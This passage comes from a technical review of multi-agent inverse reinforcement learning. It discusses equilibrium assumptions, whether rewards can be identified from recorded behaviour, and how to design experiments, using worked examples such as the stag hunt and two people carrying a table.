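Inga and colleagues give separate maximum-likelihood estimators for the cooperative, open-loop Nash and feedback Nash solutions. The cooperative estimator fits one distribution over trajectories, based on the summed costs. The open-loop estimator fits a separate distribution for each player, based on that player's cost alone. The feedback estimator first puts the other players' control laws into the dynamics, so these players react to the state, unlike moving obstacles. It then solves a single-agent problem for each player.

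They prove that all three are unbiased in the sense that trajectories drawn from the fitted distribution have the same expected cost, measured with the true weights, as trajectories drawn from the original one. In the cooperative case, this holds only for the summed cost. The theorems do not establish that the estimated weights equal the true ones on average, and quite different weights can give the same expected costs.

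The proofs also assume that the feature averages in the recordings equal their expected values under the true weights. For open-loop games, this has to hold for every player's distribution at once. But if two players have different costs, their distributions generally have different averages, and one set of recordings cannot match both.

In the simulations, the estimators reproduced noise-free trajectories closely. The table gives the largest error as a share of the signal's largest value. In the noisy case, the noise had 1% of the signal's power.

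| Solution and system | States, no noise | Controls, no noise | States, with noise | Controls, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, nonlinear | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Open-loop Nash, nonlinear | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 28.8% |
| Open-loop Nash, linearised | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 37.5% |
| Feedback Nash, linearised | 1.3% | 3.2% | 30.1% | 38.2% |

The estimated weights were less accurate than the trajectories. In the feedback game, player 1's weight on the beam's angle was estimated as −0.375 instead of 1, which would imply that the player prefers a tilted beam. Each estimator also received data generated by the solution it assumes, so these tests do not measure how much worse the results get when an estimator assumes the wrong solution.

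### Identical agents and large crowds

If all the agents are alike, the analyst needs only one reward and one policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017) define a swarm as a group of interchangeable agents that each observe only their own surroundings. They prove that if swapping any two agents doesn't change the probability of the starting positions, agents with the same observation have the same expected future reward, which reduces the inverse problem to a single-agent one.

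In this model, the other agents follow the same policy and change when it changes, so they are not treated as obstacles. The solution is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which the shared policy is each agent's best response to everyone else using it. For 200 particles in the Vicsek model, the method inferred a reward for being aligned with neighbours. Using data from the whole swarm reproduced the alignment better than using data from one particle. The method divided the possible turns into 13 options, so it did not have to deal with the difficulties of continuous actions.

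Mean-field games extend the same idea to very large populations. Each agent responds to the distribution of all the others' states rather than to particular agents. An earlier inverse method treated the whole population as one decision-maker that maximises the average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this reduction to a single-agent problem holds only when the agents cooperate fully.

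Similarity between agents does not by itself justify treating them as a team. Suppose identical, selfish drivers choose between road A, which always takes one hour, and road B, which takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers who use it. They all choose B, since it never takes longer than A. The average journey would be shortest, at 45 minutes, if half of them took A. An analyst who sees everyone on B and assumes that drivers minimise the average journey time has to conclude, wrongly, that they find A at least as bad as a two-hour journey.

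Chen and colleagues instead look for a reward under which the observed policy is best for one individual, given the observed crowd. This again takes the others' behaviour as fixed, but the assumption is sound here because one driver in a very large population barely affects the traffic.

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five small models with 100 agents each. In the three non-cooperative models, the individual method came close to the experts, while the population method deviated more. After a change in the dynamics, the policies derived from the learned rewards differed from the correct ones by 0.31 for the individual method and 1.13 for the population method in an investment model, and by 7.09 and 7.55 in rock-paper-scissors. In the two cooperative models, both methods performed well, but the individual method needed fewer recordings because each round supplied 100 individual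 trajectories and only one population trajectory. None of the models had more than ten states or three actions, and they leave continuous ones to future work.

### Noisy equilibrium and shared signals

The quantal response equilibrium avoids several of the assumptions above because it lets agents make mistakes, have different rewards and decide independently. But assuming the wrong noise level for an agent rescales its inferred reward, so we need to know two agents' relative noise levels to compare how much they care about something.

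The model still assumes that agents choose independently once they know the state. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) calls the choice of equilibrium concept a central challenge and notes that drivers often coordinate partially. In a correlated equilibrium, agents can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, as long as no one gains by ignoring it.

Suppose a sign in the corridor tells two walkers to keep right on some days and left on others, but the recordings leave out the sign. Each walker goes right half the time, and they never block each other. A model in which the walkers choose independently can match how often each goes right if it treats both as indifferent to being blocked, although they actually follow the sign to avoid it.

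### Limited reasoning about others

An equilibrium requires each agent's expectations about the others to match what they do. In level-k models, each agent instead reasons for a limited number of steps. A level-0 agent treats the others as stationary, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent responds to level-1 agents, and so on.

If both table carriers reason at level 2, person 1 shifts by 0.78 on average and person 2 by −0.375, compared with 1.14 and −0.86 in equilibrium. An analyst who assumes equilibrium would still infer $c = 3a$ from person 1's data, because person 1 happens to predict person 2 correctly. But person 2 expects person 1 to shift by only 0.5 and so compensates too little. From person 2's data, the analyst would infer $c \approx 0.92a$, as if person 2 cared much less about the table.

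*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) infers the levels together with the rewards. For each candidate reward, the method computes a noisy policy at every level. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each level as the interaction proceeds, and adjusts the reward weights to make the recordings more likely on average over the levels.

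They tested it on real cars merging into an occupied lane, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. One baseline assumed that every driver reasons one step deep. The other assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance and fitted each driver's behavior as a response to the other's known trajectory. The trajectory error is the average distance between the real and regenerated paths.

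| Assumption | Trajectory error | Correct decisions on yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Level inferred for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step deep | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower roles fixed | 24.02 | 60% |

The assumptions also changed the inferred preferences. When the model inferred the drivers' levels of reasoning, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with the right of way mainly valued progress and comfort. When the model assumed one step of reasoning for everyone, both drivers appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. In an example regenerated under this assumption, both cars first tried to yield and became deadlocked, unlike the real cars.

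The results favour inferring the levels, but the test set is small. If each interaction counts as one decision, the percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct decisions out of 15. The comparison also leaves out the noisy equilibrium, so it does not show that levels describe people's reasoning better than equilibrium does. Tian and colleagues used a grid of 250,000 states for two cars. They assumed that a driver's level stays constant, though they noticed that drivers may briefly compete for the higher level at the start of an interaction.

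### Mistaken beliefs about others' goals

Agents who reason perfectly can still be wrong about what the others want. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of two drivers who each misjudge which lane the other wants. Both drive too cautiously and get stuck. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's goals might conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

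Suppose person 2 wrongly thinks that person 1, like person 2, wants to stay put. Person 2 then expects the table to remain straight and doesn't shift on average. If person 1 doesn't know about the mistake and shifts by 1.14 as before, the table slants. An analyst who assumes shared knowledge concludes that person 2 has $c = 0$. Person 1 also appears to care less about the table, with $c = 0.75a$, because person 2 didn't make the compensating shift that person 1 expected.

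Khan and colleagues assume that each agent has its own estimate of everyone else's objective. Each agent computes a Nash equilibrium of the game it believes it is in and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. The inverse method uses the gradients of these equilibria to search for the objectives and beliefs that best reproduce the recorded behavior. It handles continuous actions, nonlinear dynamics and constraints, but finds only local solutions. For linear-quadratic games, they prove a lower bound on the prediction error of methods that assume shared knowledge. The bound depends on how much the agents' views of the game differ.

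With this flexibility, the analyst has to infer $n^2$ sets of weights for $n$ agents instead of $n$, since each agent has its own objective and an estimate of every other agent's. Some beliefs may also have no effect on behaviour, in which case the recordings contain no information about them.

### Can recordings reveal the right assumption?

If the rewards are unrestricted, no recording of the agents' behaviour can refute the assumption that they play a Nash equilibrium. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if each agent's reward is the same for every outcome. The analyst has to restrict the rewards, for example to a few features or to weights that all agents share, before the data can contradict a model of how the agents interact.

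With such restrictions, some assumptions predict different patterns in the recorded actions. Independent agents' actions should be uncorrelated once the state is known, while a controller would give the table carriers' actions a correlation of −0.75. About a dozen recorded pairs of shifts would usually be enough to detect a correlation that strong. Its cause is harder to establish, because a shared signal, or reactions too quick for the video frames to capture, could also produce it. Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that, for arbitrary recorded systems, they cannot exclude a central controller that sees the whole swarm.

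Disturbances can distinguish open-loop from feedback play. If someone bumps into the follower halfway, an open-loop leader continues with its fixed plan, while a feedback leader adjusts to the new state. An experimenter can arrange such a disturbance, but an analyst who has only a film can use this test only if one happened to occur.

Recording the same agents with different partners also helps. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the same behaviour can come from self-interest or from a wish to help or harm others, and demonstrations from several groups can separate an agent's own reward from its concern for others. A new partner can also test a model of how the agents interact, since a model that fits one pair by distorting the reward weights is likely to predict the next pair badly.

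Predicting new recordings is a fairer test than fitting old ones. Khan and colleagues' model includes shared knowledge as a special case, so its best fit to the old recordings can never be worse than that of a model that assumes shared knowledge, even if the agents understand each other perfectly.

When none of these tests is possible, the analyst can at least fit the same recordings under several assumptions. For carriers in a noisy equilibrium, the estimated ratio $c/a$ is 3 under the correct model, about 2.2 under a model in which each carrier treats the other as an obstacle, and about 1.9 under a model with a single controller. All three fits give the table more weight than the targets, so this conclusion does not depend on which model is chosen. But fits can also agree on a false conclusion. If person 2 had misjudged person 1's target, the equilibrium and obstacle fits would both wrongly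 indicate that person 2 doesn't care about the table.

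## Which rewards the observed behaviour can and cannot single out

An analyst usually cannot determine the agents' rewards, even with unlimited recordings and exact knowledge of how the agents respond to one another. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it exactly or up to a harmless change, such as adding a constant. Otherwise, the analyst can only describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the recorded behaviour counts as rational.

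Freihaut and Ramponi define this set for agents in a Nash equilibrium. A reward function belongs to it if, for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s),$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected future reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' recorded policies. A lone agent's reward has to satisfy the same kind of inequality, and a constant reward always does. Several agents bring a further ambiguity, because each inequality changes one agent's policy and keeps the others' as recorded. The inequalities therefore put no limit on an agent's rewards in situations where the others do something they never did in the recordings.

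### A stag hunt that could be another game

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the version they use for calculations, each hunter receives 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. The game has two pure equilibria (ones in which neither hunter randomises), one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

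Suppose the recordings show both hunters hunting stag every time. Hunter 1's reward is then feasible if, when hunter 2 hunts stag, hunter 1 gets at least as much reward from stag as from hare. The same condition applies to hunter 2 with the roles swapped. Either hunter's rewards when the other hunts hare can be anything. The table shows the true rewards and two alternatives from the feasible set, with hunter 1's reward first.

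| Choices | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first alternative, stag is better whatever the partner does, so the hunters have no coordination problem and the hare equilibrium disappears. In the second, the hunters mainly need to avoid both choosing hare, and the two mismatched outcomes become equilibria. If one hunter switches to hare, an analyst using either alternative would predict that the other keeps choosing stag, whereas in the true game the other would switch too.

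The second alternative works only because hunting hare gives the same reward as hunting stag when the other player hunts stag. If the analyst required the recorded choice to be strictly better, the mismatched outcomes could no longer be equilibria. But the first alternative would still fit the recordings, and they would still not determine whether both hunting hare is an equilibrium.

Such mistakes can lose agents a lot of reward when the game continues. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two agents receive 1 per step for ever after making matching first choices, and nothing after mismatched ones. From recordings of one matching equilibrium, an analyst can infer a feasible reward under which mismatched choices are also an equilibrium. If new agents trained on that reward settle on mismatched choices, each could have gained at least 101 by choosing differently, with a discount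 factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. Freihaut and Ramponi call the largest such gain the Nash imitation gap, and here it grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, splits the problem into one single-agent problem per agent. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Fu and colleagues with noticing the limits of a single equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi's own first remedy is to require that a feasible reward rationalise every equilibrium of the true game. But the recordings rarely show more than one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

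A reward chosen from an ambiguous set can still be useful. Freihaut and Ramponi recorded two agents crossing a 3-by-3 grid and picked a feasible reward that made the recorded actions better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. When they put an obstacle in the middle, agents that copied the recorded behaviour failed, because one of them walked into the obstacle and never reached its goal. Agents that used the inferred reward did better, given enough samples. The reward only had to remain useful after a change in the surroundings. Predicting how an agent would treat a partner with different habits is harder.

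### What noisy choices add

Freihaut and Ramponi's second remedy is to replace the Nash equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, which they call entropy-regularised. Each agent is then noisy and takes every action now and then, so its partner's choices also depend on the rewards for rare outcomes.

For the stag hunt, let $G$ be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and $L$ what the hunter loses by it when the partner hunts hare. The true values are $G = 3$ and $L = 1$. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, a hunter with noise level $\tau$ hunts stag with a probability $p$ that satisfies

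$$\tau \log\frac{p}{1-p} = qG - (1-q)L.$$

The February 2025 preprint by Freihaut and Ramponi gives an example in which one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. The preprint states the noise parameters as 0.5 and 1, but under the definition it uses, those would produce frequencies of 99.6% and 95.2%. The published frequencies fit noise levels of 2 and 1. With these, and before rounding, the two hunters' choices give

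$$0.894\,G - 0.106\,L = 2.58, \qquad 0.784\,G - 0.216\,L = 2.14.$$

The solution is $G = 3$ and $L = 1$, which rules out both alternatives in the table. The four rewards remain unknown, because adding a constant to both of a hunter's rewards against a given choice by the partner changes neither $G$ nor $L$. This doesn't matter for predicting choices, since every equilibrium of this game depends only on $G$ and $L$.

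The calculation works because the analyst assumes that both hunters have the same rewards, and because their noise levels differ. Each hunter therefore faces a partner with different habits, which supplies a second equation. If both had a noise level of 1, each would hunt stag 94% of the time and the two equations would be identical:

$$0.941\,G - 0.059\,L = 2.76.$$

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do $G = 2.87$ and $L = -1$, which make stag the better choice in every case. Even a game of the second type fits, with $G = 0$ and $L = -46.5$. Because of the noise, such a game needs an enormous penalty for both players hunting hare. This makes it look implausible, but only a limit on the size of the rewards rules it out.

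This may explain the results of a simulation in which Freihaut and Ramponi drew feasible rewards 10,000 times. Rewards fitted to a Nash equilibrium created new pure equilibria, while those fitted to a noisy equilibrium did not and correlated more strongly with the true rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi bounded the rewards, so extreme values could not occur.

Some games still have several equilibria after regularisation, although Freihaut and Ramponi also say that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. The corridor with two walkers and unit noise has three quantal response equilibria, and so does the stag hunt with a noise level of 0.25, where both hunters choose stag about 3%, 13% or almost 100% of the time. The equations for $G$ and $L$ hold in all of them, so the lack of uniqueness doesn't affect the inference. But an analyst who uses the inferred reward to predict new behaviour must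 again guess which equilibrium the agents will reach.

### Rewards for joint actions, evidence about averages

The general version of the hunters' equation shows how much noisy behaviour can reveal. For agent 1 in a game with two agents,

$$\sum_{u_2} \pi_2(u_2\mid s)\, r_1(s,u_1,u_2) = \tau\log\pi_1(u_1\mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(s')\mid s,u_1\big].$$

The policies come from the recordings, and an analyst who knows the dynamics can compute the expectation on the right-hand side for any candidate $V_1$, but two things are still undetermined.

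The observed behaviour leaves agent 1's reward ambiguous in two ways. First, any choice of $V_1$, the agent's value for each state, gives a reward that fits. This ambiguity also exists with a single agent, and MA-AIRL, the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues, tries to absorb it with a separate network. Second, the left-hand side of the equation gives only an average over agent 2's actions, so any change to agent 1's reward that preserves this average does not change the behaviour.

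Single-agent theory has a way to handle the unknown $V_1$. If the analyst sees an agent pursue the same reward under two different sets of dynamics, each set gives an equation like the one above with its own value function. With $|S|$ states, the two value functions have $2|S|$ unknown entries. When the equations determine all but one of these, the reward is known up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that in a game, a change of partner can replace a change of environment, because agent 1's next state also depends on what the partner does.

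However, their theorem requires agent 1's average reward to be the same with both partners. If the reward depends on what the partner does, a partner who behaves differently will usually change that average. The theorem is therefore most useful when the partner affects where agent 1 ends up but not the reward agent 1 gets for a given action.

### Separable rewards

The average stops being a problem if agent 1's reward is the sum of a part for its own action and a part for its partner's:

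$$r_1(s,u_1,u_2) = f_1(s,u_1) + h_1(s,u_2).$$

Averaging over the partner's actions then adds the same number to all of agent 1's options. In a one-step game with a known noise level, agent 1's choices reveal $f_1$ up to a constant but nothing about $h_1$, since agent 1 cannot influence its partner's action. With many steps, Freihaut and Ramponi show that data from two environments can determine $f_1$ when the partner behaves the same way in both. If the partner behaves differently, the data can also determine $h_1$, provided the equations are sufficiently varied.

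In the preprint, the one-step problem needs no second environment if the game is zero-sum as well as separable. Agent 2's reward is then $-f_1 - h_1$, so agent 2's choices reveal $h_1$ in the same way as agent 1's reveal $f_1$. Together, the two agents' behaviour determines the whole reward up to a constant.

The drawback of separable rewards is that, in a one-step game, agent 1's best action is the same whatever agent 2 does. This excludes the stag hunt, the penalty for slanting a table and the penalty for a collision. Over many steps, the agents can still interact through the state. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that separable rewards are therefore not restrictive, because the state can record the outcome of a joint action. For example, a collision penalty can depend on the walkers' positions. But the ambiguity remains in another form, because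 agent 1's choice now reveals an average over the states to which agent 2's behaviour might lead.

### Zero-sum games with a few unknown weights

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* drops the separability assumption and instead limits the number of unknowns. The payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the joint action, and the game is zero-sum, so both players' choices depend on the same weights. If one player has $m$ actions and the other $n$, their choices provide $m + n - 2$ equations. The weights are identifiable exactly when $d$ of these equations are linearly independent. If each player has ten actions, their choices can therefore identify at most 18 weights, while an unrestricted payoff table has 100 entries.

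Even when there are at least as many equations as weights, the equations may not be independent. Suppose one agent hides on the left or the right and another searches one side. The searcher gains $\theta_L$ for finding the hider on the left and $\theta_R$ for finding it on the right, and the hider loses the same amount. This gives two equations in two weights. With unit noise, $\theta_L = 2$ and $\theta_R = 1$, the searcher looks left 52% of the time and the hider hides there 36% of the time, and these frequencies determine both weights. But if the weights are equal, both agents choose each side half the time whatever the weights' size, so the analyst can infer that the weights are equal but not how large they are.

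For such cases, the paper constructs a set of weights that contains all the feasible ones with high probability and shrinks towards the true feasible set as data accumulate. An analyst who needs a single answer can take the smallest weights in the set. The paper extends the method to Markov games by first estimating the long-run values, then subtracting the value of the next state to get the reward. For this to work, the rewards, dynamics and long-run values must all be linear in the same known features.

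### Two table carriers with nothing to correct

The basic problem is the same with continuous actions, and the two people carrying a table are the simplest example. Their average shifts revealed the ratio of $a$, the weight on missing a target, to $c$, the weight on slanting the table, only because one of them wanted to move.

If both targets are zero, both average shifts are zero whatever the weights, so the table stays level on average. Only the variance depends on the weights, and it gives $a + c = 4$ as before. Even with more recordings of the same pair, this cannot distinguish a careful pair with $a = 1$ and $c = 3$ from an indifferent pair with $a = 4$ and $c = 0$.

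Observing person 1 with a different partner lets the analyst separate $a$ from $c$. As before, person 1's average shift is $m_1 = (a g_1 - c\,m_2)/(a+c)$, where $g_1$ is person 1's target and $m_2$ is the partner's average shift. Suppose the new partner has the same weights as the old one but wants to move two units to the right. The partner then shifts by 1.14 on average, and person 1, whose target is still zero, shifts by −0.86 to compensate. If person 1 were indifferent to the partner's shift ($c = 0$), person 1's average shift would be zero. The ratio of person 1's shift to the partner's is $-c/(a+c) = -0.75$. The variance gives $a + c = 4$, so $c = 3$ and $a = 1$.

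Two partners with different averages are also enough when the target is unknown. The slope of $m_1$ against $m_2$ gives $c/(a+c)$, the intercept gives $a g_1/(a+c)$, and the variance gives $a+c$. These three measurements determine the three unknowns, $a$, $c$ and $g_1$. They also distinguish the careful carriers from the earlier pair who had suitable targets and no interest in the table but behaved in exactly the same way.

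The slope estimate is much more precise when the partners' averages are far apart. With 100 recorded shifts from each person in each pairing, and partners whose averages are 0 and 1.14, the standard error of the slope is about 0.05. If the averages differ by only 0.1, it is about 0.6, so the analyst can hardly tell a slope of −0.75 from zero. This method also assumes that person 1's weights stay the same with a new partner and that person 1 correctly anticipates what that partner will do. Agents that are still learning may vary their behaviour without anyone replacing them, but then the second assumption is doubtful.

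### Continuous rewards of unknown shape

The quadratic form makes the inference in that example much easier, because it reduces the reward to a few weights. Without it, the analyst has to recover a surface $r_1(u_1, u_2)$, but person 1's behaviour with one partner gives only a single curve, the average of that surface over the partner's shifts. Each new partner adds another curve. The analyst can never recover terms that depend only on $u_2$, since they add the same amount to all of person 1's options.

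In practice, even many partners may not reveal the surface, because averaging blurs it. Suppose person 1's reward for some action rises and falls in a wave as the partner's shift changes, and all the partners have Gaussian shifts with variance $1/8$. The averages retain 54% of the wave's height if it repeats every two units, 8.5% if it repeats every unit, and about 0.005% if it repeats every half unit. A penalty with a sharp edge, such as one that begins when two walkers come within a certain distance, contains many fine waves, so the recordings could show roughly where the penalty begins but not how abruptly. Partners whose shifts vary less would blur the surface less, but the analyst would need more of them to cover the same range.

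### Why the finite bounds do not carry over

Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the samples needed to recover the feasible set is proportional to the number of joint actions. When the experts play a noisy equilibrium, the bound is also proportional to $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that either expert gives to any action. This factor comes from dividing by the probability of the partner's action. When both stag hunters have unit noise, each hunts hare 5.9% of the time, so the reward against a hare hunter has a weight of only 5.9% in the average. An error of 0.01 in the average can therefore mean an error of 0.17 in that reward. At unit noise, $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ is about 80,000, and halving the noise raises it to about 25 billion.

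The bound is useless for continuous actions because it grows as the number of actions rises and as the smallest action probability falls. If an analyst sorts each agent's actions into $k$ bins, there are $k^2$ joint actions, and the rarest bin has a probability of at most $1/k$. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as $k^6$, or $k^{12}$ with two action dimensions per agent. In the two-dimensional case, halving the bin width multiplies the bound by at least 4,096. The actual growth is worse because real policies are far from uniform. In the original table example, Person 1's density at a shift of −3 is about $10^{-30}$ of its peak. In the limit of continuous actions, no single action has a positive probability, so counting how often each one occurs gives no information.

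The bound in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* has a similar limitation. With $N$ recorded pairs of actions, the squared error of the estimated payoff table is at most proportional to

$$\frac{m^2 + n^2 + (m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. This also grows without limit as the bins become finer. The paper notes that its frequency counts become inefficient with many actions and suggests maximum likelihood for models with few parameters.

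These are upper limits on what particular counting methods need, so the problem may still be solvable when those methods fail. For example, estimating the scale of the carriers' weights from the variance relies on the policy being Gaussian and doesn't require observing a rare action.

### What single-agent theory offers

For a lone agent, the basic identity survives the move to continuous actions. Freihaut and Ramponi restate a theorem by Cao and colleagues for finite actions: given a policy that takes every action with positive probability, each choice of value function $V$ corresponds to exactly one reward, namely

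$$r(s,u) = \tau\log\pi(u\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,u\big].$$

The same algebra works if $\pi$ is a density instead of a list of probabilities. Putting this reward into the soft Bellman equation gives back $V$ and $\pi$, because a density integrates to one just as probabilities sum to one. A single agent's continuous policy therefore determines its reward up to the choice of $V$. The test for whether a second environment fixes $V$ can't be applied directly, because it checks the rank of a matrix with a row for every state and action.

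The identity also shows that the analyst has to estimate a log-density. If the density has two derivatives, the error of a standard kernel estimate shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/(4+D)}$, where $N$ is the number of observations and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data in one dimension, 8 times as much in two and 45 times as much in seven. If the state is continuous, $D$ includes its dimensions too. For example, predicting a walker's sideways and forward movement from two walkers' positions and velocities involves ten dimensions, two for the movement and eight for the state, so halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

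In a game, the analyst can estimate each agent's density separately, so the other agents' actions don't add to $D$. Only the state grows with the number of agents. However, this estimate still gives the reward averaged over the others' behaviour. Recovering the reward for joint actions requires either a restriction such as the quadratic form or recordings with different partners.

### Regrouping the agents

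*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* uses different partners to separate what an agent wants for itself from what it wants for others. In its model, agent $i$'s reward in a group of $n$ is

$$R_i(s,u) = r_i(s,u_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,u_k).$$

The intrinsic reward $r_i$ depends on the state and the agent's own action. The altruism level $\lambda_i$ is the weight on the other agents' average intrinsic reward, which is 0 for a selfish agent, positive for a helpful one and negative for a hostile one. The game is zero-sum if every agent has $\lambda_i = -1$, and all $n$ agents share one reward if every agent has $\lambda_i = n-1$.

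Within a single step, an agent cannot affect the others' part of its reward, so altruism influences its choices only through what an action makes possible later. Suppose someone holds a door 62% of the time for a person who gains 3 by getting through. At unit noise, holding the door is then worth 0.5 more to the holder than letting it close. The holder could be selfish and value holding doors at 0.5, or could dislike it by 1 and have an altruism level of 0.5, since 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If the next person gains nothing from the open door, the selfish holder still holds it 62% of the time, but the altruist holds it only 27% of the time.

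The paper's theorems concern discrete actions and agents in a quantal response equilibrium. With one group, the intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if the analyst knows every altruism level, because the value functions can still vary freely. If the analyst sees an agent in two groups whose behaviour leads to sufficiently different dynamics, the agent's intrinsic reward is known up to a separate constant for each state, or up to a single constant if the agent is selfish. An altruist's behaviour also depends on the others' intrinsic rewards, so the analyst has to identify those too. If every agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, all the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant. According to the paper, not knowing the altruism levels creates no further ambiguity under the same conditions.

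Forming these groups takes only one extra agent. Adding a third agent to a pair makes three pairs possible, and each agent appears in two of them. For larger groups, three combinations of the $n+1$ agents are always enough. A biologist with recordings of fixed pairs of animals could therefore learn more by swapping partners than by filming the same pairs for longer.

The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The first assumption is reasonable for familiar partners but not for strangers, and swapping partners tends to pair strangers. The second would fail for an animal that helps only its kin. If the door holder liked the first person better, the analyst would mistake this preference for a difference in what the two people gained.

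In the paper's experiments, an agent trained to cooperate could behave adversarially if the rewards used to train it mixed the two motives. This can happen because the reward inferred for a hostile agent includes its wish to harm others, so a program trained to help that agent would also help it harm them.

### Choosing which interactions to observe

Regrouping relies on the existing differences between the available partners. An analyst who controls one of the agents can instead choose its behaviour to be as informative as possible. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this for Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds to it. In the paper's setting, the follower responds with maximum-entropy noise, and the leader knows its own reward and tries to infer the follower's.

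The inferred reward is judged by the plan it leads to. The leader plans as if this reward were true, and the error is how much worse that plan is than the best plan for the true reward. Two rewards that lead to equally good plans count as equivalent, so this goal is easier than identifying every weight.

A passive observer sometimes cannot achieve even this goal. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed leader policy is not enough, whichever policy that is. No method can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss falls below a certain positive amount, however many responses the observer records.

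The table carriers show how this can happen when the follower's target is unknown. Suppose person 2 leads, always with an average shift of −0.86, and person 1 follows with an average shift of 1.14. Person 1 may be careful, with $c = 3$ and a target of 2, or indifferent to the table, with a target of 1.14. Now suppose person 2 wants person 1 to stay put. If person 1 is careful, a shift of 0.67 to the right achieves this on average. If person 1 is indifferent, person 2's shift has no effect on person 1. Person 2 can find out which is the case only by trying a different shift from the original.

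Their algorithm chooses the leader's policies accordingly. After a warm-up phase, it repeats three steps:

1. Calculate which leader policy would produce the most informative response, given the current estimate of the follower's weights and the data so far.
2. Use that policy and record the follower's action.
3. Fit the weights again by maximum likelihood to all the recorded actions.

For the first step, it uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of a response changes with the weights. With the table carriers, an informative leader would alternate between shifts that are far apart. Estimating the slope to the same precision takes 130 times as much data when partners' averages differ by 0.1 as when they differ by 1.14.

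Bergerault and colleagues prove that after $K$ adaptive interactions, the leader's loss is at most proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on the size of the weights relative to the noise. Here $d$ is the number of weights. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than $K^{-1/2}$ in general. For $d \ge 32$ and $K \ge 4d$, they construct a game in which every algorithm has an expected loss of at least

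$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

for at least one possible reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest reward. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many interactions. The two results agree on $K$ but not on $d$. Bergerault and colleagues also state a bound on the average loss that grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, though averaging the high-probability bound would not by itself remove the extra factor.

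The main term depends on the number of weights but not on the number of actions, which a result for continuous actions would also need. But the theorem covers only finite sets of actions, and the required number of warm-up rounds grows with the number of follower actions. It also grows with $d^2$ and exponentially with the size of the weights relative to the noise. When the weights are large relative to the noise, the follower rarely takes its second choice, so the analyst needs more rounds to learn how the follower values it. Bergerault and colleagues say that the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up in practice, or none.

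The algorithm was tested on a simulated game in which rangers patrol against poachers and infer what the poachers value. Over 50 repetitions, it roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, which included choosing patrols at random and methods that learn from one fixed equilibrium. The fixed-equilibrium methods had an advantage because the test gave them recordings from an equilibrium that a real analyst would not know how to find.

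The theory covers only single-step games, and Bergerault and colleagues leave longer games as an open problem. In a longer game, the leader would also have to steer the follower into informative states. With walkers or cars, some of the most informative states are near-collisions, which an experimenter may be unwilling to create.

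## Inferring the rewards of agents that are still learning

Agents that are still learning have not yet adapted to one another, so a method that assumes equilibrium can infer the opposite of what they want. In the reduced corridor game, a clean pass is worth 4 to each walker and a block is worth nothing. Suppose walker 1 used to go right 90% of the time and walker 2 10%, so they usually blocked each other. Each then responds, with unit noise, to the other's old habit. Walker 1 now goes right 4% of the time and walker 2 96%, and clean passes fall from 18% to 8%. An analyst who assumes the new habits are an equilibrium must conclude that a clean pass is worth about −3.5 instead of 4.

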